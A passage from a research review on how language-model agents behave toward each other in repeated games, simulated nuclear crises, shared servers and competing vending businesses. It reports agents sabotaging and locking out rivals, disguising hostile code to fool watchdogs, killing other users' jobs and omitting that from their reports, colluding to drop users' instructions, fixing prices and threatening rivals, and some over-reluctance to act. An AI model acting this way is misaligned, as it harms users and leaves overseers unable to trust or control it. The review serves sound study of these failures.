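The weights, payoffs and horizon stayed the same in each row, so the amount of visible history must have caused the decline. But a longer history also makes the prompt longer, which might confuse a model whatever the history contains. To test whether length alone explained the decline, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game and replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried, though less when they kept more of the real rounds, so the content of the record matters. This doesn't prove that the agents were making a mistake,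 since any reciprocating player would cooperate with a partner that seemed to have cooperated for 78 rounds.

Pairing agents with different memory lengths helps show which one undermines cooperation. When a copy of Llama-4-Scout that saw 80 rounds of history played the Trust Game with a copy that saw only 2, the one with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less often, although both had played the same rounds. The mechanism resembles grim trigger. A single stray defection provokes retaliation, and an agent continues to see both for as long as they remain in its history. An agent that sees only two rounds soon stops seeing them.

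Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the game that was hardest for it, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 visible rounds cooperated 100% of the time when it answered immediately and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. This was the most extreme case, but other models also showed large drops. The models often listed past defections in their reasoning, which may make retaliation easier to justify.

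Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, which it was not trained on. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general rather than to reason about the future.

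The seven models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and several of the stronger models of the seven resisted the decline in some games. *CoopEval* found that the number of visible rounds made little difference to newer models in repeated games, but it compared only two, three and four rounds. Tests over hundreds of rounds are needed to tell whether a long memory is harmful in a newer model.

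### Are the models reciting textbooks?

Language models were trained on a lot of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they might recognise the game and repeat the standard answer. Several studies tried to prevent this. Tewolde and colleagues left out the names of the games, labelled the moves A0 and A1, and included the less familiar Traveller's Dilemma. The newer models still defected. Affonso randomised the labels and found very large differences between models that were presumably trained on the same textbooks. In the bidding game, Gemini Pro calculated the profit from unequal bids and used it to decide whether to keep its price low.

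A thin disguise can't rule out that a model recognizes a game, because the model can identify it from the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity may be one reason models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The stories in *GT-HarmBench* disguise the games much better, and they changed the results. Models may therefore defect in games presented without a story partly because they are reciting familiar answers. If so, those games are a poor guide to what the same models do in situations that don't look like exercises.

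*OpenSocialJax* (2026) goes further by hiding one of the rules, so a memorised answer is of little use until the agent works out which game it is playing. Each agent sees only the part of a map around it, can't communicate, and has to infer the missing rule from the effects of its own actions over five trials. It can carry evidence and written notes from one trial to the next.

### What the games leave out

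Researchers can use these games to isolate the effect of a single property, by changing the horizon, the visible history or the wording while keeping the model the same. There is good evidence that all three affect cooperation. The effect of the stated goal is less clear, because studies that give models different goals also differ in other ways. Researchers can also rerun the games whenever a developer releases a new version.

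The games are a weaker guide to how agents with tools will behave. A model playing a matrix game is told that there is another player, what the payoffs are and that it may defect. A coding agent may have to discover that a file it is about to delete belongs to somebody else's task. It can also ask a person, wait, make a copy or look for a way around a restriction, and no table lists the payoffs for these options. How often a model cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore doesn't show whether it would notice such a conflict or break rules to win it.

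Agents may also fail to help when there is no dilemma. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which agents lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, often withheld information anyway, and its private reasoning used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned this way but still did poorly because it handled the task badly. These two failures are harder to separate in a matrix game, where cooperating takes no skill beyond naming the move.

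## Do language models escalate in simulated crises and societies?

Language models often escalate in simulated crises. Three leading models played 21 simulated nuclear crises in early 2026, and in 20 of them at least one side used nuclear weapons. But the rules of those games rewarded escalation, and in a few games with looser rules, models backed down. Behaviour also depends heavily on the model, the expected length of the crisis and the goals set in the prompt.

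### Eight invented nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one language model each controlled an invented nation. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ran from trade talks to full nuclear attack, and could also send messages. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences, whichever model controlled the nations. The researchers scored each action by severity, with −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear weapons, so it takes 30 de-escalatory actions to offset one nuclear strike.

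All five models escalated initially, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even in a scenario that began without any attack. GPT-3.5 escalated most, with its average score rising from 10 to 26 in that scenario. For most models, though, the rise was too small to be statistically significant with ten runs per condition. Military capacity grew in every condition, although the models could choose to disarm.

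In the scenario without an initial attack, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear strikes for about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose them 7% of the time. This suggests that such training prevents much escalation, although GPT-4-Base also saw less of the game's history.

These models are long out of date, and the set-up pushed them towards conflict. The prompt rated each nation's aggression and willingness to use force, and one nation's stated ambition was to gain territory. The referee, which was GPT-3.5 in every run, wrote the consequences of the nations' actions and may also have contributed to the escalation. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026), a position paper, lists escalation introduced by the refereeing model as one of five ways such war games can fail.

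### Nuclear crises between leading models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender (−95) through limited nuclear use (450) to strategic nuclear war (1000). They saw the descriptions of the options but not the numbers.

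On each turn, both models simultaneously assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that moved them up one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

At least one side reached rung 450 or higher in 95% of games. Two of the rungs above 450 are threats, so this figure may slightly overstate actual nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

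| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or higher | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. Its median highest rung per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched several nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened.

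All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne's main text attributes both cases to accidents that raised the model's choices, 725 and 950, to 1000, although some footnotes describe them as deliberate.

The deadline may not be the only cause of the change. Payne wrote different scenarios for the games with and without a deadline, and acknowledges that this makes it impossible to fully isolate the effect of time. In one deadline scenario, Payne told both leaders that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, he told them that the alternative was national annihilation, so "all options must be considered". Running the same scenario with and without the deadline would separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

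The scoring rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted in full only once either side had crossed rung 450. Destruction weakened a side's forces but didn't otherwise count against the winner. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the players had little to gain by cooperating. The tournament is therefore better evidence of how models compete than of whether they would settle a dispute when a settlement would benefit both.

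Models have escalated less under other rules. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let two nuclear-armed states set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The states avoided war, even when one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, and the game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so it is unclear why the results differed. Escalation also usually stayed limited in the simulations behind *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. Most of those crises ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

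### More players, a known end and messages

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) changed one feature at a time in a much simpler game. In each period, two copies of a model simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes rank as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection, but any attack ends the game. Every game could last ten periods, but in the basic version the agents didn't know this.

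Of the three variations, one added a third player, one told the agents that there were exactly ten periods, and one let them post public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, 320 games in total. The table shows how many games ended in war and, in the last column, what share of agents attacked.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All games | Agents that attacked |
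|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% | 49% |
| Three players | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% | 62% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% | 26% |

With a third player, individual agents attacked more often, and in their private reasoning they gave more weight to the danger that somebody would strike first. War would have become more likely even if no agent had behaved differently, because one attacker is enough to start it.

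Telling the agents when the game would end had the largest effect, although it changed only what they knew. Three quarters of these wars began in the first period. Gemini, for example, worked backwards from the tenth period, where peace has no future value, and concluded that it should attack at once. Models playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have often cooperated until near the end, but here an attack ends the game, so the victim can't retaliate. It was also unclear from the prompt whether each peaceful period earned a further payoff, and therefore how much waiting was worth.

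Allowing messages seems to have prevented wars mostly before agents had any messages to read. In the version with messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period, when the public log was still empty, compared with 51 of the 52 wars in the basic version. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from agents that started peacefully, either because they expected to be able to talk or because the prompt mentioned a message channel. Messages may have helped to keep the peace later, but peace that survived the first period rarely broke down in the basic version either.

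Chupilkin recorded each agent's private reasoning alongside its public messages. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet described doing nothing as a way to signal cooperation, and in its messages it wrote of trust and partnership. GPT-5 was often equally open about attacking, and nearly half of its messages argued for attack or pre-emption. In other games, it proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would rule out surprise.

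Claude was less candid in Payne's tournament. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher levels 60–70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Payne had the models choose their announcements and actions separately, which made bluffing an obvious option. The two games also used different models, so we can't tell from this comparison which game better reflects Claude's honesty. Chupilkin warns against treating private reasoning as a view into a model's mind, because the model writes it at the experimenter's request.

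### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI's *Emergence World* studied agents that live together for weeks. The company put ten agents in each of five copies of a town. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. The agents had jobs such as scientist or conflict mediator, persistent memories, a town hall for votes and more than 120 tools. They had to earn energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but some of the tools let agents punch, intimidate and burn.

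| Town | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 in 15 days | All ten survived |
| Mixed models | 352 | Seven died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about 4 days | All died |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |

Each row comes from a single run, though Emergence AI ran each set-up "several times". The company reports that the general pattern held, but doesn't give the number of runs or the spread of results. Fortune (2026) missed this distinction and described the study as five simulations. Gizmodo noted that the company doesn't seem to define a crime, so the counts may mix serious violence with minor rule-breaking.

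A town's crime rate did not predict whether its agents survived. Gemini's town had the most crimes, yet all its agents survived, while GPT-5 Mini's agents committed almost no crimes and died because they neglected to earn energy. Gemini's and Grok's towns had nearly the same crime rate, about 46 a day, but Grok's total is smaller because its town collapsed early. Claude's town was orderly, but its agents voted in favour of proposals 98% of the time, which may reflect a habit of agreeing more than skill at resolving disputes.

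The roles, rules and tools were the same in every town, so the comparison isolates the choice of model, as far as one run can. The most interesting result is that agents running on Claude committed crimes in the mixed town. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole group of agents rather than of a single model. The Claude agents may have copied their neighbours, defended themselves or responded to scarcity that the others caused, and the reported results don't show which. The company makes no causal claims about the models.

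### The same crisis with human experts

None of these studies shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same simulated crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the second half, a new AI weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The players advise the president by choosing from 21 possible actions. In the AI version, a single model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team and then the team's decisions. Each configuration was run for 80 games.

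The models resembled the experts on many choices, but the newer ones resembled them less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The results on aggression were mixed, although Payne summarises the study as finding models significantly more aggressive than people. In the first half, all three models were more likely than the experts to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets.

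Among teams that de-escalated in the first half, 65% of human teams took aggressive action in the second, compared with 73% of GPT-4's teams and about 85% of the other models' teams. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, even when prompted to discuss their differences. Longer discussion made all three models more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, so becoming more aggressive than its first answer doesn't always move a model away from human judgement.

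### Are the models playing a part?

A language model trained on a lot of text about the Cold War may escalate because it is continuing a familiar kind of story. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to training text that contains a lot about coercion and deterrence and much less about calming a crisis. Payne's leaders would fit such a story well, since they are much like Kennedy and Khrushchev. One is a young, Harvard-educated president who worries about looking weak, and the other is a cunning party leader of humble origins.

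Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that models given the same briefing behaved very differently. A Cold War script should also have led to careful crisis management, since the real Cold War ended without nuclear use. These points show that the story doesn't lead to only one ending, but the models could still be acting the same part in different ways. For example, Gemini, playing the party leader, wrote that it projected "unpredictable bravado". Its briefing had described the leader as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado".

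Some older evidence suggests that models don't simply act out the characters they are given. Lamparth and colleagues described the members of a team either all as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths, and neither description changed the decisions significantly. Reminding GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing had no effect either. But the models may have ignored the descriptions while writing dialogue for six people at once, and a newer model that follows instructions more closely might not ignore them.

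Another objection is that nobody dies in a simulation, so a model has no reason to hold back. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences. In a further test, they added that it was "purely a simulation" with no impact on human lives. Average escalation didn't change significantly for any of the three models tested, though GPT-3.5 may have become less violent. The models may not have treated either statement as true. Even so, a real crisis would also reach a language model as text, and if the model is connected to working tools, an attack it orders while role-playing does the same damage as any other.

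The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. Rivera and colleagues tested eight versions of their set-up and found average escalation fairly stable, but GPT-3.5 took far fewer violent actions when they removed the nations' goals. More recent models can react strongly to a single word. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. With only the countries' names swapped, Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 trials when it led the United States, but never struck the United States in 12 trials when it led China. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern.

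Chupilkin argues that no experiment can sample all possible prompts, and that researchers should ask whether an effect holds across models within one design. By that standard, the effects of a known end to the game and a third player are well supported, since both raised the rate of war for every model that had room to become more warlike. The rates themselves are much less informative, because a model that starts a war in 95% of games with one prompt might do so far less often with another.

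Researchers could separate a general disposition to escalate from role-play, and both from a competent pursuit of points, by changing the story, the scoring and the character independently. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change | Disposition to escalate | Role-play | Pursuit of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules, but an unfamiliar story without nuclear powers | Still escalates | Changes with the story | Still escalates |
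| Same story, but escalation loses territory | Still escalates | Still escalates | Stops escalating |
| Same story and rules, but a leader with the opposite character | Still escalates | Follows the character | Still escalates |

Each test should start from the same point, because one unlucky early move can change a whole game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) does this by fixing nine rounds of a crisis in advance, asking the model to play only the tenth, and varying only the language of the prompt. It also found that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so a questionnaire can't replace the game.

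A stricter test would give an agent an ordinary job and real tools, with no assigned character or mention of a rival, and let it discover that another agent's work is in the way. If the first agent chose a harmful option when a harmless one would also get the job done, neither a Cold War story nor an assigned character could explain the choice.

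## What do tool-using agents do when their tasks collide on a shared computer?

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of a Claude model sabotaged one another on a shared server when each had a programming task incompatible with the other two. The copies didn't know at first that the others existed, and nobody had given them a persona or told them to compete. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested milder conflicts, where the users' requests allowed a reasonable compromise, and found that the agents often failed by doing too little.

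### Three migrations of one program

In Anthropic's experiment, three agents worked in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held an application's backend (the part that runs on a server), written in Python. One agent had to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. It could end up in only one of these languages, so at most one agent could succeed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 with each model. The company says behaviour it had seen in real-world use inspired the experiment, but gives no details.

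Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The fights then tended to follow a loop:

1. Something undoes an agent's work, and the agent doesn't know why.
2. The agent concludes that somebody is interfering deliberately.
3. It protects its own version, for example with a watchdog program that checks what is running.
4. It sabotages the others, for example with scripts that keep finding and stopping their programs.
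5. It takes away the others' access to the server.

The loop reinforces itself because when one agent protects its work, the other sees unexplained interference. When the Rust agent restores its version, the Go agent's work disappears again. At first the agents wrongly suspect each other of hostility, but then they do start sabotaging each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that estimated their partner's intentions entered a similar loop when moves often went wrong.

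Agents disguised some of their hostile code as routine system software or as another agent's work, and Anthropic describes some of the code as self-replicating malware. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would leave it alone.

Agents could also recognise that locking out other users would cause harm and still reason towards doing it. A Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other users' administrator rights. It called this "very aggressive" and potentially harmful to real colleagues, but weighed it against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. This comparison left out the option of stopping and asking somebody.

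### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A fight ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

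The agents could agree truces once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. Many then apologised in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their hostile code, explained the clash and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that the other agents had acted with integrity while it had "behaved badly".

Anthropic counts some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as truces even though one agent won by force before later reversing the lockout. The 98% measures how fights ended, so a run in which two agents lost access for an hour could count the same as one in which no agent did any damage.

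In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest in which they tested how well the application performed in each language, and the winner kept the backend. In one run, the Rust agent proposed this partly because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that favored it. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up their migrations. The contest resembles Powell's lottery for an indivisible prize, but here the losers kept their word even though nobody enforced the result.

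The contest worked out less well for the users. A blog post, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), points out that two of the three didn't get the migration they had asked for. At least two had to be disappointed, so the stronger objection is that the agents chose which two, using a test that one side had proposed. The users might have had reasons other than speed for preferring Go. Such a truce ends the conflict between the agents, but it comes close to collusion, because the agents agree among themselves to drop their instructions.

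### Capability and restraint

Anthropic concludes that the ability to get along with other agents is separate from other capabilities. The main evidence is that Mythos-class models weren't strictly better at getting out of the conflict, and often locked out the other agents before resolving anything. A more capable agent finds the forceful option sooner and is more likely to succeed with it.

The oldest models did worst and Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, so the results don't show that a model's ability is unrelated to how it handles conflict. Anthropic blames the older models' behaviour on a recurring failure to consider the other agents' goals, and working out those goals is also a skill. It seems that some abilities help agents end a conflict while others make their attacks more effective, and that a new model may improve at either. Anthropic says agents also need the judgement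 to stop and defer to a person when things are ambiguous. Developers may find this harder to train, because they also want agents that get past obstacles without help.

Newer models can also seem better at working together because they avoid each other. In another experiment in the post, between 10 and 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game in a shared code repository. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were ever merged or closed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. The agents in the migration experiment couldn't avoid each other this way because all three needed the same server.

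### What the set-up supplied

Four conditions made the migration fights easier to start or harder to stop: the agents' goals were mutually exclusive, they had administrator rights over the shared server, they had no ready-made way to talk, and no person was available to settle the dispute. Anthropic reports varying the model but none of these conditions, and all three agents were copies of the same model in every run. The comparison shows that the choice of model matters a great deal, but not which of the conditions the fights depended on.

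Without administrator rights, no agent could have disabled another's account. But the agents could still have overwritten each other's work, since each had to install its version on the same machine, so narrower permissions would probably have made the fights milder without preventing them. A message channel might have done more to prevent them, because an agent that found its work undone could have asked who did it before assuming the worst. But the agents could leave notes for each other in the code throughout, and many did so only after the sabotage had begun, so they may have failed to ask mainly because it didn't occur to them.

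The blog post argues that contradictory tasks and full administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use, so the 98% is not a rate for deployed systems. Broad permissions alone are common, though. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes organisations where several agents share one system for building and testing code. These organisations grant permissions by role and seldom change them, but assign tasks hourly, so every agent can access far more than its current task requires.

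The two sources disagree about the remedy. The blog post recommends giving workers as few privileges as possible, while *Permitted but Unauthorized* argues that real systems can't fit permissions to each task. Both could be partly right. An owner may be unable to restrict access to every file for an hour at a time, but hardly any programming task requires the power to disable a colleague's account.

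### Four shared resources

Paliskara and colleagues compared two ways of serving a group of people. In one, a single agent, the coordinator, received everyone's requests. In the other, each person had their own agent, and the agents shared a scarce resource. The researchers ran most teams both with and without messaging. They used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, and are releasing 74 as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

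The table gives results for teams that could exchange messages. The first three rows show the percentage of the best achievable outcome.

| Environment | What the agents share | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | An overnight budget for running AI models | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
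| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |
| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | About half the coordinator's rate | – | About half the coordinator's rate | – |

In one API key scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens (fragments of text), but the budget is 100 million. One researcher needs results for a launch decision on Monday, while another writes that Friday would be fine. A compromise is fairly easy to find, but somebody has to act on it, because all the jobs start automatically and can use up the budget without finishing.

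When tasks collided, often no agent acted. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol's acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. The rules let any agent cancel any job, with a record of who did it. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. They all had the same permission, so the difference comes from the models. Runs where this happened usually had better group results than other runs of the same scenario, probably because somebody had to cut jobs when demand exceeded the budget.

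The Claude agents in the clinic were too reluctant to move existing appointments. They could fit in an urgent patient that day only by moving a routine appointment, which the clinic's rules allowed. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day. Sonnet 5's agents mostly offered an alternative, such as a waiting list or advice on self-care.

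Some clinic scenarios also split the relevant facts between agents. In one, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, calls to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. Splitting the facts made most teams less successful. But in 57% of the cases that Opus 5's agents missed, the agent that last dealt with the patient already had all the relevant facts and failed to act on them.

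In the personal assistant environment, one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of completed runs, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But agents often checked out before the message arrived, so the request was in the ordering agent's context in only 47–67% of these runs. Agents honoured the request in 56–68% of runs when they had seen it, and in 19–36% when they hadn't. They also overrode it at some point in about two thirds to three quarters of runs. According to Opus 5, which judged the transcripts of both Claude models, an agent made a baseless claim about a person in more than half of the Claude runs. The researchers didn't check these judgements against human ones.

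### When talking helps

The researchers isolated the effect of a message channel by running teams with and without one. In the API key environment, the channel raised Opus 5's score from 7% to 30% and Sonnet 5's from 2% to 12%. In the clinic, most models did as well or better without it, and Opus 5's success rate was 81% without messages and 70% with them. The clinic's agents could already see one another's bookings and write notes on patients' records, so a channel seems most useful when agents have no other way to learn what the others need.

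The fixes were just as specific to each environment:

| Environment | What helped | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A lead agent that ranked the jobs, even if it could only give advice | Further instructions to the lead about reserves, or to the others about deferring to it |
| Merge queue | Telling every agent the order of priority | A lead without guidance, which lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38% in the hardest scenario |
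| Clinic | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on second-hand information | More messages, for most models |
| Personal assistant | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages | Letting only a lead place the order |

The last row compares restricting who can place an order with restricting when it can be placed. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with no changes, 46% honoured the request. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference, at 47%, but blocking the order while messages were unread raised the share to 73%.

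An instruction that helped one model could lower another's score. In the merge queue, Sonnet 5's best result without a lead came when agents knew the order of priority and the owner of the last item had to stand down. The stand-down rule lowered Opus 5's score in all three scenarios, although these tests had only four or five runs each.

Some teams beat the coordinator once they had the right fix, but these comparisons favour the teams. In the clinic, the extra instructions raised Opus 5's teams to 95%, compared with 84% for a coordinator that never received them. In the API key environment, the lead was told to put the budget where it would do most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. However, the researchers kept only clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well, which may have widened the original gap in the coordinator's favour.

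### Is this conflict or miscoordination?

When each user has their own agent, the agents serve different people and each sees only part of the information. Partial information alone can make agents much less successful. *CooperBench* (2026) found that two coding agents working towards a shared goal do much worse than one agent with the same total work. In pairs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent. Pairs used up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced clashes but not failures.

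The merge queue also partly tests whether divided loyalty matters. Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents a charter with instructions to treat their four changes as one release. In the hardest scenario, this raised Opus 5's score from 65% to 81%, but Sonnet 5's only from 55% to 58%, and Opus 5 did slightly worse with the charter in the other two scenarios. The losses count as conflict under the definition used here, since the users want different things. But many of them probably happen because agents leave messages unread or wait for someone else to decide, and agents with identical goals would have those problems too.

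### Incompatible goals and competing ones

The two experiments differ in much more than their goals:

| | Contradictory migrations | *Worse Together* |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Only one can succeed | Most leave room for compromise |
| Agents in a run | 3 | 4 to 52 |
| Awareness of others | None at first | Teams with messages can look up the others |
| Message channel | None provided | With and without |
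| Permissions | Administrator rights | Narrower, and varied in some tests |
| Typical failures | Sabotage and lockouts | Stalling, overriding and acting too early |

The two studies don't establish that incompatible goals cause fights while competing goals cause confusion. The Claude models in the second study could have cancelled other people's jobs and rarely did, which fits this idea. But they were also different models from most of those in the migration experiment, and they knew from the start that they were sharing the budget with colleagues. An agent that knows this has an innocent explanation when something interferes with its work. Repeating the migration experiment with an added sentence telling each agent that two others were working on the same server would show how much of the fighting came from the agents not knowing about one another.

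Agents can cause serious harm even when their goals merely compete. In a case from *ClashBench* (2026), an agent running on a Qwen3.6 model needed memory on the computer's only graphics processor for a small job. Two other users' training runs occupied more than half of that memory. The agent first took them for leftovers from old programs, then identified them as training runs and stopped them anyway, and its own job succeeded. No other agent had attacked or obstructed it, so it removed the obstacle without first going through the stages of suspicion and self-protection.

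In another case, an agent replaced a file that a running program was still writing to. In its final report, the agent gave the new file's length, format and checksum and explained how it had put the file in place, but didn't mention the other program. An owner who read only the report would have thought the job had gone smoothly.

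## How do agents treat each other when they compete for money?

When language models run competing businesses, some fix prices with their rivals, break those agreements, threaten price wars and lie to suppliers. Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. Agents in the simulation can email their rivals, unlike the coding agents that fought over a server.

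### A year of selling drinks

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the original test, in which one agent ran one vending machine. The models of the time struggled to stay coherent, and every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a "meltdown" loop.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current single-player version, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks its vending machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. According to the prompt, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year counts. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

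The Arena puts several of these businesses at the same location. Agents may trade and cooperate, but each has its own score, and customers almost always choose the cheapest product. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the goal as making more money than the other models. An agent that cared only about its rank would gain nothing from a deal that raised everyone's profit equally, and would benefit as much from ruining a rival as from selling more. The agents' interest in price agreements suggests that they cared at least partly about how much money they had.

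### Cartels and broken truces

In the February 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It recruited all three into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World, an unofficial website about the model. Futurism reported that the cartel set the price of water at $3 and that Opus 4.6 sold goods to its rivals at a markup.

By May, Anthropic had changed the training of its Opus models, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better aligned. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one game it agreed to a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. It told one rival that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival would run out of money first.

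Cartels also use such threats to stop members from breaking their agreement. The threats work like the punishments in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, except that customers benefit if someone carries them out.

Andon Labs gives the number of games for each of the next three rounds.

| Round | Models | Arena games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
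| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined one in every game |
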